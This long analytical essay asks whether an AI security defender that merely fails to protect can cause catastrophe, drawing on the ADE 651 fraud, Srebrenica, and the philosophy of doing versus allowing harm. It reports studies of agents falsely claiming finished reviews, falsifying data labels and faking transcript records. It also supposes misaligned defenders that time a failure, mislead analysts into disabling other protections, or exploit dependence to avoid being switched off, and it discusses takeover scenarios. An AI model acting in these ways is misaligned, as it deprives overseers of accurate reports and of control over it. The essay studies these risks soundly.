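James McCormick, a British businessman, sold the ADE 651 as a bomb detector. It was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna and no battery. His company claimed that the user's static electricity powered it, and that plug-in cards tuned it to explosives or drugs up to a kilometre away. Iraqi police and soldiers used it at hundreds of checkpoints, often instead of searching vehicles by hand.

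James McCormick sold more than 7,000 devices as explosives detectors, for between $2,500 and $30,000 each, according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R -v- James McCormick* (Hone, 2013). He modelled the devices, which cost less than $50 to make, on a failed American golf-ball finder. Hone said they detected explosives no better than chance.

Hone thought soldiers believed in the device partly because McCormick was a good salesman and partly because his promotional material made fraudulent claims. Using the device could also seem to confirm that it worked. Its loose antenna swung with small wrist movements that the user didn't notice, and guards who search enough cars will sometimes find a weapon by luck. When the device failed, people could blame the operator. One Iraqi policeman said it didn't work correctly if the user was tense, and a general at the Interior Ministry blamed its shortcomings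 on poor training.

Anyone who tested the device properly could see the problem. In 2009 a guard and a driver for *The New York Times*, both licensed to carry guns, took two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used it, and nobody found the weapons. The US Army examined one of the devices with X-rays that year and concluded that it had no means of detecting explosives. In January 2010 a Cambridge University laboratory opened one of the cards for the BBC and found only the kind of tag that shops use to stop theft. Britain then banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan.

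In 2013 a jury found that James McCormick had known the bomb detectors he sold didn't work, and Judge Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. BBC News' *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed* reports that police said some checkpoints were still using the devices at the time.

It is harder to say how many people died because of the device. The prosecutor told the court that Iraqi deaths were the "inescapable conclusion", BBC News reported. Hone, more cautiously, accepted that nobody could prove the device had caused a specific death or lost limb, and that checkpoints had also used other detection equipment. But he was satisfied that the fraud had promoted a false sense of security and "in all probability" contributed materially to deaths and injuries.

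Hone's distinction is reasonable. To blame the device for one bombing, an investigator would have to show that the bomb passed a checkpoint where guards relied on the device, and that they would otherwise have found the bomb. The general claim requires only that hand searches would have stopped some of the bombs that got through. If so, a checkpoint with the device was worse than one with no detector, because guards without a detector would have searched more cars.

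### AI agents that report work they did not do

McCormick knew that his claims were false. AI agents now make many false claims about what they have checked, though it is often unclear whether they "know" the claims are false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service and deciding whether a payments service was ready to release. They planted defects in the files, asked each agent to explain what its review had covered, and compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened.

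The test generously credited an agent with reading a whole file if it saw a single line that appeared nowhere else, and every model could fit all the files into its working memory. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In about four-fifths of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report.

| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
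|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| It skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |

The false claims did not cause the agents to miss defects. Agents that had read all the evidence for a defect reported it 83.2 per cent of the time, against 1.8 per cent for those that hadn't. Agents missed the most defects in the runs where they admitted a gap, but the users in those runs knew that someone still had to look. In 622 of the other 988 runs (63 per cent), the agent skipped at least one file without admitting it.

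These rates would probably be lower on easier jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed the files to demand thorough reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of them.

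In one case, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors but kept only the line of output showing that the tool had checked 236 files. The agent reported "All clean," although that line didn't show whether the code had passed, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version. A hospital could easily receive the same report about a security patch while still running its old, vulnerable software.

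The mistakes also tend to make the agent's work look better than it is. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, examined their final reports in two kinds of task. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code whose final version had never run. Users of these agents therefore have more reason to doubt a report of success than one that admits partial completion or failure.

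### What developers measure

Developers report that newer models mislead users less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts misleading statements in final reports on coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions and verification. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as its successor, Astra. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results don't measure how often either model misreports ordinary work.

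Anthropic's results also appear to have improved a great deal. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports a 4.6 per cent rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for that model, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in the test by Smyth and colleagues, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports hid or denied a gap in its review. The two tests are too different for one result to disprove the other, but a buyer who saw only the 4.6 per cent figure might trust a long security review far too much.

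### Flaws that AI reviewers missed

An AI's accurate report of its work can also give false assurance if the AI misses too many flaws. The only way to measure how many it misses is to test it on flaws that someone already knows about. Across all their runs, Smyth and colleagues' agents missed about half of the planted defects, some of which did not concern security.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested AI tools on known vulnerabilities in C and C++ software. KNighter, a tool built to find such flaws, found none in the three categories tested. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, found the most. Some tools missed flaws because they didn't identify which functions allocated or released memory and other resources. Others identified the functions but didn't examine every place where the program used them.

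Newer models do better, at least on some software. OpenAI also reports results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests how well models discover flaws in the large programs that browsers use to run code from websites. Astra scored 85.4 per cent, GPT-6 Sol 66.3 and GPT-6 Luna 34.2. If these scores are the share of known flaws each model found, the models missed about 15, 34 and 66 per cent. A hospital that chose Luna, the cheapest of the three, could therefore miss more than four times as many flaws as one that chose Astra.

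Miss rates like these make an all-clear weaker evidence of safety than the owner in the example supposed. If the chance of a serious flaw is 10 per cent before the review and her reviewer raises no false alarms, an all-clear from an agent that opened every file lowers that chance to 3.5 per cent, given the 32.4 per cent miss rate in Smyth and colleagues' test. An all-clear from an agent that falsely claimed to have opened every file lowers it only to 6.1 per cent. She should keep her precautions in both cases, even though the first agent's report of its work was true.

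### Mistakes, overconfidence and deception

An AI makes an honest error when everything it has seen supports its report but the report is wrong. For example, it might read all of an infusion pump's code, fail to recognise a flaw and report that the code looks safe. An AI is overconfident when its report goes further than its evidence, as in the "All clean" case. It deceives only if it has information that contradicts its report and gives the report anyway to make someone believe it.

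If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, its own record contradicts the claim, so this is more than an honest error about the code. It still doesn't prove that the agent was trying to mislead anyone, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no judgement about intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. An agent could also learn to claim completion during easy training tasks, where it always finishes the work, and keep doing so when the work becomes long and tedious.

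According to OpenAI, its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. That may have helped, but Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

Apollo Research found stronger evidence of deception, which OpenAI's card reports. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, but when asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs whose instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Astra's low rate is weak evidence that it would be honest outside tests, given how often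 it recognised them. The data also concerned the treatment of AI systems, which gave both models a possible motive to falsify it that they wouldn't have in most security work.

How people should respond to a false report depends on its cause. If the defender makes honest mistakes, people can test it on flaws they already know about, measure how often it is wrong, and allow for that. If it is overconfident, they can correct much of the problem by asking for the evidence behind each claim. A deceptive defender could answer correctly about every known flaw and lie only about the one that mattered, so its measured error rate might be close to zero.

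### Whether a false report is an omission

In the bounded-downside argument, the worst case is an omission, in which the defender doesn't find the flaw, write the patch or raise the alarm. But wrongly telling the hospital that its network is clean is an act, and it can leave the hospital less careful than it would have been without the defender. The court that sentenced McCormick likewise punished him for fraud, not for failing to stop any particular bomb.

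When a defender leaves something out, it is less clear whether it has wrongly said that all is well. In 27.5 per cent of the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' test, the agent didn't claim to have read everything but didn't mention the unread files either. Someone who asks for a full review and receives a finished report will naturally assume that the review was full, so the agent communicates something false by handing over the report. Even silence can do this. If a hospital and its vendor have agreed that the defender will send a message only when it finds an intruder, the staff will take a night without messages to mean that it has found none.

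The owner should estimate a 3.0 per cent chance of compromise whether a concealing defender sends a false all-clear or fails to send an alarm she was expecting. But a defender that can write reports has more ways to mislead her. Suppose one of the hospital's analysts notices strange traffic from a scanner late at night and asks the defender about it. If the defender had stopped working, the analyst would get no answer and would investigate. A deceptive defender could say that the scanner was installing a routine update, or that the alarm from another security product was a known fault. It could even recommend turning that product off. If the analyst agreed, the defender would have used a person to weaken the hospital's other protection, without any network access that an engineer would call a means of attack.

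Supporters of the argument could stretch "failing to protect" to include false reports. That would save premise 2, that the worst a misaligned defender can deliver is no protection, but only by changing its meaning. Premise 3 would no longer follow, because a hospital that has received false advice isn't in the same position as one that has received none. Supporters could instead limit the argument to defenders that don't report, such as the air filters in Buterin's imagined outbreak. This works better, but it leaves out most AI defenders. A patching AI has to tell someone what it patched, and an intrusion detector is useless unless it reports intruders.

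### Discounting the reports

Supporters also make a more practical reply, that a report harms nobody until someone acts on it, and users can allow for the chance that it is false. The owner who assumes a 20 per cent chance of concealment arrives at 3.0 per cent, keeps her precautions and loses nothing by receiving the report. If everyone reasoned this way, false reports would cause much less harm, and the loss might stay close to the baseline.

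This reply is right about an owner who bases no decisions on the defender's reports, but she gives up much of their potential value. In this example, with a 20 per cent chance of concealment, an all-clear never justifies dropping the precautions, so she pays for them whether or not the defender is honest. She can still benefit from its alarms and patches. To save money on other safeguards as well, she has to trust the defender at some point, and a deceptive one can mislead her then.

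She also needs to know how much to discount the reports. Fable 5's results differed so widely between tests that she might reasonably put the chance of a misleading report at 5 per cent or 40 per cent. She wouldn't learn quickly from experience either. Many of the developers Yang and colleagues studied discovered a false report because the software visibly failed. One restarted a server after an agent claimed to have fixed it, and got the same errors as before. But a compromised network may work normally for months, so a false report about it can go unnoticed until the attacker does something noticeable.

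Checking an agent's report against its records is more promising than guessing how much to discount the report. Yang and colleagues built a program that compares each claim in a report with the commands the agent ran and their results. It caught 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60 per cent when they simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims. A deceptive agent that knew which kinds of claim the program tended to miss could get more than the remaining 13 per cent past it.

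The records may also be false. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and experimented with tampering. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, that found clear evidence of faked commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A check against the record therefore works only if the agent can't write to it.

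Many of the people at risk can't decide for themselves how far to trust a defender's report. A patient wouldn't know if a hospital had cancelled an inspection after its defender reported that the network was safe, just as people in Baghdad had no say in whether checkpoint guards trusted the ADE 651.

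## Can a failure to act cause a catastrophe without any attack by the defender?

A defender can cause a catastrophe just by no longer protecting people, but only under certain conditions. A serious threat must come from somewhere else, many people must depend on the defender, and the protection must fail either in many places at once or at the worst possible time.

A loss can be worse than the no-defender baseline without being a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The paper measures how bad an outcome is against two reference points. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly a world without the benefits people have built up. An outcome is more catastrophic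 the further it falls from the first towards the second. If the two values were 100 and 0, an AI that left people with 70 would have undone 30 per cent of those benefits. The measure depends on how much people lose, so an AI could score very badly on it without attacking anything.

### Many copies of one model

Correlated failure is when many protective systems fail together from a shared cause. Suppose a region has 100 hospitals, each with an AI defender that has a 1 per cent chance of being down in any given week. The region can cope if intruders shut down as many as five hospitals, because the others can take their patients. If the defenders fail independently, the chance that more than five are down in a given week is about 1 in 1,900. If all 100 are copies of one model that fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1 in 100, and every hospital is unprotected when it happens. On average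 one defender is down in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference in risk.

Real copies would fall between these extremes, since hospitals run different software and give their defenders different instructions. But copies share what they learned in training, so an attack that one fails to recognise will probably get past many of the others. They may also depend on the same company's servers and receive the same faulty update on the same night. If training gave the model a reason to hold back in certain conditions, every copy has that reason, and they could all stop work in those conditions without communicating.

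### Failing at a chosen moment

A miss rate counts every attack equally, however much is at stake. Suppose a defender faces 1,000 attacks, of which 999 would cause 1 unit of loss each and one would cause 10,000. If the defender misses 2 per cent of attacks at random, the expected loss is about 220 units. If it stops all the small attacks but misses the large one, its miss rate is only 0.1 per cent, but the loss is 10,000 units, about 45 times as much.

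A misaligned defender could produce the second record by working well for years and then failing once. None of the studies of neglect discussed earlier found a deployed defender doing this, but a study that ended before the failure would have shown only excellent performance.

Timing can matter even when the defender is aligned. An attacker who finds a gap in its protection can save it for a war or an epidemic, when hospitals are full and nobody has staff to spare. Using the gap earlier would gain the attacker little and might lead the developer to close it.

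### "What failure looks like"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a whole society might become this vulnerable. Christiano thinks training could produce AI systems that seek to expand their own influence. At first they would gain it by being useful and looking harmless, for example by making money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Some would fail badly, such as an automated company that runs off with the money, and people would deal with those cases while handing more and more work to AI.

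Christiano argues that society would eventually be unable to recover from a correlated automation failure. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, because their control after a collapse would matter more to their goals than satisfying existing institutions. He expects recovery to first become impossible during something like a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and this shock could itself start the collapse. A few automated systems would go wrong and worsen the disturbance, putting other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained for. Those systems would fail too, and frightened people would make things worse. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

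Much of the collapse could consist of omissions. Defenders might stop reporting intruders, and in one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order that is ignored. Some systems would have no aim and would fail only because the conditions were unfamiliar. But powerful systems that people can't get rid of would remain afterwards, and omissions alone would not keep people from regaining control.

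The researcher Carl Shulman commented that the post's wording hid this second part, and that some readers had missed that the AI systems would end up controlling military force and taking humanity's resources. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. His account therefore doesn't show that neglect alone leads to a permanent loss of control. But neglect could cause the collapse, and a defender with no means of attack could contribute to it.

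Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that the systems would fail together on purpose. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which might be impossible to recover from but is very unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination. He also suggested that AI systems might act because they expected people to take back lost influence.

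Ngo later reread the post and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He thought the post was too vague about what the systems would do and didn't distinguish between shocks that society could and couldn't recover from. This criticism is fair, since Christiano gives no model of how the failures would spread. Christiano also said in the comments that he thought people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

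Ngo's point about coordination is stronger against a seizure of power than against neglect. AI systems with different aims would have to cooperate, or at least not fight one another, to hold on to power after a collapse. But copies of one defender could all stop protecting people at once just by responding the same way to the same event.

### Srebrenica

Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, shows that people under protection can suffer a catastrophe even when their protectors attack nobody. War began in Bosnia in April 1992, and by March 1993 Bosnian Serb forces had driven 50,000 to 60,000 people, mostly Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims), into about 150 square kilometres around the town. That month the commander of the UN force in Bosnia told a crowd there that they were under UN protection and he would not abandon them, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant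 to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999).

On 16 April 1993 the Security Council demanded that everyone treat Srebrenica as a "safe area" free from attack. It gave the UN force no means to enforce this, and UN officials told the force's commander that the resolution didn't oblige him to protect the town. When the Council considered adding other towns in May, an adviser to the Secretary-General said the force would need at least a brigade, about 5,000 soldiers, in each. The force's mandate eventually included deterring attacks on six safe areas. When the attack on Srebrenica came, the Dutch battalion there had 150 lightly armed fighting soldiers.

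The people of Srebrenica gave up some of their own protection under an agreement that the UN force arranged in April 1993. Bosniac fighters were to hand over their weapons in exchange for a ceasefire and a company of UN troops. They handed over about 300 weapons, many of which didn't work, and moved many others out of the town.

They also lost a chance to leave. Sadako Ogata, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, had written that saving the people trapped there would take either a much stronger international presence or a large-scale evacuation. The Security Council seemed to rule out evacuation, which it feared would complete the "ethnic cleansing" of the area, but it didn't provide a force able to defend the town. Convoys had taken 8,000 to 9,000 people to safety by the end of April 1993, when the evacuations stopped. The Bosnian government had opposed them too, and its president later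 said this had been a mistake.

Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995. The Bosniac commander asked for his side's weapons back, but the UN force refused. One UN officer later explained that "it was our responsibility to defend the enclave, not theirs". The Dutch commander's superiors discouraged his requests for air support on 6 and 8 July. His soldiers fired warning shots but never fired directly at the attackers. Just before the final assault, he urged Bosniac fighters to withdraw from positions south of the town because he expected NATO air strikes. The attackers entered the town on 11 July before NATO had used its air power against them. They emptied the area within 48 hours and killed thousands of men and boys over the following days.

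The residents of Srebrenica had believed that the Security Council's authority, the peacekeepers and NATO aircraft would keep them safe. But the attackers judged correctly that air power would not stop them. UN officials had repeatedly said in public that they wanted to use air power only as a last resort, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan concluded that the Serbs "timed their attack on Srebrenica well".

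It is much less clear that the people of Srebrenica would have been better off without the safe area. A Security Council mission that visited in April 1993 thought that without the agreement to disarm, there would probably have been a massacre, possibly of 25,000 people. Military experts consulted by the UN largely agreed that the Bosniacs could not have held the town for long on their own, and Annan thought that returning their weapons would probably have made little difference. The safe area may therefore have delayed a massacre for two years. The clearest harm it may have done was to make evacuation seem less urgent, but the people were also under siege, and the Bosnian government had its own reasons for keeping them there.

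People also disagree about what the protectors could have done. Annan, who had headed UN peacekeeping for much of the period and so was partly judging his own department, wrote that nobody could say with certainty that stronger action by the Dutch soldiers would have saved lives. *The Fall of Srebrenica and the Failure of U.N. Peacekeeping* blames UN officials for refusing their own troops' requests for support. Joris Voorhoeve, then the Dutch defence minister, later said that the town did not have to fall, according to the Bosnian news channel N1. He regrets not pushing hard for heavier weapons for the soldiers.

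The comparison with AI has other limits. The Dutch soldiers were so badly outnumbered that willingness alone would not have let them do their job well, whereas a misaligned defender might be able to stop an attack and choose not to. A hospital can usually decide whether to buy a defender, while the people of Srebrenica had very little choice. Responsibility for the killings lies with those who ordered and committed them. Still, Srebrenica makes it hard to argue that failing to protect people is a minor harm just because the protector never attacks.

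### When switching off is not safe

People who suspect a machine of working badly usually do well to turn it off. Researchers who study the side effects of AI have found cases in which this isn't safe. A designer can't list everything that an AI should leave alone, so some designers penalise it for changing the world more than necessary. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the general form:

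*score = reward for the task − λ × distance from the baseline*

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, and the baseline is usually what would happen if the AI did nothing. An AI that does nothing therefore receives no penalty. This works for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

The baseline can also hide smaller harms. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), an AI is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Since coffee would spill in the crash anyway, the AI is not penalized for spilling it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that this kind of baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, may incline an AI to do nothing just when safety requires it to act. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value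 on Altruism* (2025) still uses it, partly because it never penalizes an AI for not acting.

The main danger from an AI defender is that it fails to act. In the loss model, a hospital that relies on its defender loses 40 units a year if the defender stops, and 10 if it misses a quarter of attacks. With a defender that misses a quarter of attacks, the hospital loses 30 units a year less than if it switched the defender off today, but 8 more than if it had never adopted it, because its yearly loss before adoption was 2 units.

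The baseline that Marklund and colleagues propose starts when the AI becomes available, so for a defender it should describe the hospital before anyone relied on the defender. But penalising an AI for departing from the original state of the world can lead it to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt because the vase would have been there if the AI had done nothing. A defender trained this way might fix a flaw, collect its reward and then reintroduce the flaw.

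Switching off a defender looks safer than it is because the harm appears after a delay. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that a comparison with doing nothing has to extend far enough ahead to include delayed effects. A hospital could switch off its defender and see no change for a month because no serious attacker tried in that time.

Dependence gives the defender leverage even if it never makes a threat. Managers have a reason to leave it on as long as the hospital would lose more by switching it off than by tolerating its poor work. A misaligned defender that understood this could neglect some of its work without being switched off. The managers could escape this dependence by rebuilding the fallback before switching off the defender. But if the defender learned of the plan, it would know that its leverage was about to end. Wei Dai thought AI systems might act in this kind of situation.

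A planned handover would be safer than a sudden stop. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a default policy they know is safe, though they say this takes time and isn't always possible. For the car, the default might be to keep following the road. For the hospital, it might be to disconnect the pumps in a set order while staff take over. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues considered the general problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

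### Does catastrophe need a coincidence?

A passive defender can do great harm only if it fails while someone or something else is attacking, so two unlikely events must coincide. Suppose that defender failures and serious attacks each occur in one week per century on average. If they are independent, the chance that both happen in the same week during any given year is about 1 in 520,000, so a sceptic could reasonably give other risks priority.

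A failure and an attack are more likely to coincide if one depends on the other. If in one year in ten an attacker is ready to strike and watching for a failure, the chance of both in a given year is 1 in 100 for the failure times 1 in 10 for the attacker, or 1 in 1,000. The chance is also 1 in 1,000 if the defender has a 10 per cent chance of stopping work whenever a serious attack comes. Either kind of dependence makes the combination about 520 times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. A war could also link them, by bringing attacks and putting the defender in conditions it had never met.

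The objection is strongest for threats whose timing no one chooses, such as an earthquake or an accidental release of a virus, when the defender's failures are unintentional and unrelated to the threat. It is much weaker for human attackers, and hardly applies where attacks are constant. At Srebrenica, the attackers had surrounded the town for years, so a failure of protection was enough to cause a catastrophe.

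### Would variety or early warnings prevent it?

A region is less vulnerable to a single bad update or blind spot if its hospitals use several different defenders. Variety also strengthens Ngo's objection, since systems with different aims would find it harder to coordinate. But two products with different names may use the same underlying model or cloud provider. Even systems that share neither could fail together if a war put them all in unfamiliar conditions, as in Christiano's cascade. Attackers can also look for the hospitals with the weakest defender. How much a second defender helps depends on how often both miss the same attack.

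Several layers of protection can also depend on one another without people realising it. Srebrenica seemed to be protected independently by UN soldiers, NATO aircraft and its own fighters. But the soldiers were counting on the aircraft, the aircraft needed approval from UN officials who were reluctant to use them, and the fighters were urged to leave their positions because the Dutch commander expected air strikes. When the air strikes didn't come in time, the soldiers and fighters were weaker as well. Variety is still the best of these answers to correlated failure, provided someone checks which dependencies the different defenders share.

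There is also some reason to hope that small failures would warn people in time. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Christiano's post, expected AI systems that learn by trial and error to cause several public outcries before they found harms that people wouldn't notice. He thought developers would patch the systems after each outcry, and mistrust after major failures would slow adoption. People did notice the refusals and false reports described earlier, which are warnings of this kind.

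Christiano worries that fixing small failures might leave people without any medium-sized ones to learn from. A hospital could watch its vendor fix dozens of minor faults without learning how the defender would behave in a war. A defender that was waiting for an emergency would also try to give no warning. Another commenter, niplav, pointed out that a group of AI systems would struggle to do this, because each would have a reason to move before the others, and one that moved too soon would alert people.

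Warnings also have to reach people who can act on them. On 4 July 1995 an aid worker saw what looked like military preparations near Srebrenica and sent an agreed coded message to a colleague in the town, who passed it on to the Dutch battalion. When the attack began two days later, UN officials in New York were holding a scheduled meeting with the countries that had supplied troops. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the attack, because the news hadn't reached them.

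## Do ethics and law treat failing to protect as a lesser wrong?

The bounded-downside argument draws part of its appeal from the common moral belief that letting harm happen is less bad than doing it. On this view, a defender that lets an intruder into the hospital's network is less worrying than an AI that breaks in itself, even if the same patients suffer. Philosophers call a version of this belief the doctrine of doing and allowing.

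Fiona Woollard's survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, begins with a rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. He sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If he stops to free Charlie, the other two will die, so it seems he may drive on. In a second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and he can get through in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. Pushing it seems wrong, although one man dies and two live in both versions.

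Philippa Foot began the modern debate in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, revised 2025), she thought that people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove something that would have stopped it. She also thought that a right against interference is usually stronger than a right to help, so pushing the boulder is harder to justify than driving past.

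On Foot's account, a defender that ignored an intruder would be allowing harm. On the usual reading of her account, a defender that switched off a separate firewall would also be allowing harm, because it would only be removing an obstacle. But she didn't count every failure to act as allowing. She wrote that an actor who doesn't turn up generally spoils the performance rather than letting something else spoil it. A defender is like the actor in one respect, because other people have made plans that depend on it.

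### What the doctrine does not claim

Warren Quinn took the doctrine of doing and allowing to mean that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it. On his view, an unjustified omission can still be as bad as an unjustified act. He drew an analogy with police officers, who can more easily justify entering a home without permission than ordinary citizens can. If they break in without a good enough reason, their conduct is at least as bad as a citizen's would be.

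A defender that can't stop two attacks at once may have a good reason to let one through, as the rescue worker did, but a misaligned defender that leaves a flaw open because it wants the hospital to be easy to break into does not. Quinn's version of the doctrine doesn't make that omission any less wrong.

James Rachels made a similar point in 1975 with two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Nobody should let either man look after a child, whether or not they behaved equally badly. Rachels thought they did. Frances Kamm disagrees, because she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life.

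Some philosophers have tried to distinguish doing harm from allowing it by asking whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This test resembles the no-defender baseline, and it gives an odd result once people rely on a defender. If the hospital had never had the AI, it would have kept the analysts who might have caught the intruder, so a defender that does nothing may count as doing the harm.

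But the test has the well-known problem that it can classify allowing harm as doing harm. Shelly Kagan imagines a king who refuses to feed his penniless younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and wouldn't have starved, yet the king clearly only lets him die. So the hospital can't prove that its defender did harm just by showing that the hospital would have been better off without the defender. Jonathan Bennett thought the test didn't excuse agents either, because "I could have prevented it" is very different from having had nothing to do with it.

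### When a protector withdraws

Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) examines protection that is provided and then taken away. In one example, someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. McMahan thinks that an enemy who takes the net away kills the jumper, but that the firefighter lets the jumper die if he moves the net to catch two other people. Both remove the net, so a rule that treats every removal alike gets one of the cases wrong.

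According to McMahan, someone who removes protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection and it either needs more from them or hasn't started to work. Otherwise, they do harm.

Lange's *On Fetal Rights* describes two more of his examples. In the first, a boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, but after several hours he grows bored and hungry and takes it out. He lets the people in the flooded town die, because the protection needed his continued effort. In the second, someone seals a cracked pipe to keep poison out of a neighbour's water, then comes back and removes the seal. That person kills the neighbour, because the repair needed no further effort from anyone.

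These tests give different answers for different failures of an AI defender, if the AI counts as the provider of its own work.

| What the AI does | Who provided the protection | Needs more from the AI? | Already working? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops watching the network | The AI | Yes | Yes | Allows harm |
| Abandons a half-written patch | The AI | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| Removes a finished patch | The AI | No | Yes | Does harm |
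| Turns off a separate alarm system | The hospital | No | Yes | Does harm |

The AI may not really be the provider. In later work, McMahan held that protection still needs something from its provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. An AI defender owns nothing, and the hospital pays for its electricity and licence. If the hospital is the real provider, an AI that shuts itself down is more like the enemy who takes the net. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that deciding who owns the resources is already a moral judgement, so it can't help show that killing is morally worse than letting die.

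None of the three tests depends on whether anyone has come to rely on the protection. Quinn's example of a helpful neighbour shows that reliance may matter little to the classification. A man usually stokes an old neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. Quinn thought the man had allowed the death, even though the neighbour wasn't in danger as long as the man kept coming.

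McMahan's account deals with reliance through a further condition: the person who withdraws help must not have caused the need for it. A vendor that persuaded the hospital to dismiss its night analysts would fail this condition. McMahan later treated causing the need and withdrawing the help as separate acts. On this view, someone who infects a man with a deadly disease and then withdraws his treatment kills him by infecting him, while the withdrawal itself only lets him die. Similarly, the vendor's harmful act would be its advice to dismiss the analysts, which would do its damage when the breakdown occurred.

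The 2005 critique describes a case closer to that of a hospital that has adapted to its defender. A machine gives a dying man a drug, and his body adapts so thoroughly that he would die of shock if the drug stopped. According to the critique, switching off the machine would kill him, because the withdrawal creates a new cause of death. A hospital that has thrown away its paper records is in a partly similar position. Harm to the hospital still requires an intruder, but an intrusion it could once have handled might now close it.

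People who create a danger also seem to owe its victims more than a bystander would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the man about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. She seems obliged to warn the man, although a bystander who could save either one drowning person or five should normally save the five. If a developer encouraged a hospital to drop its safeguards and then learned that the defender had stopped working, the developer would have a similarly strong duty to warn the hospital.

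### Does the distinction matter in itself?

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, give the distinction no weight in itself. *Rich and Poor*, a book chapter on world poverty, says that the difference between killing and allowing to die has "no intrinsic ethical significance". Rachels likewise held in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. Consequentialists can still explain why a typical killing seems worse. For example, a typical killer wants someone dead, while a person who doesn't give to famine relief usually wants no one to die. This difference disappears if a misaligned defender wants the attack to succeed.

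McMahan had doubts too, although he had tried hard to make the distinction precise. His summary of the 1993 article says that the intuitions behind the distinction may be "not so well grounded as one could wish". In a passage reproduced on a web page called *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person and letting two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the loss of an entire extra life.

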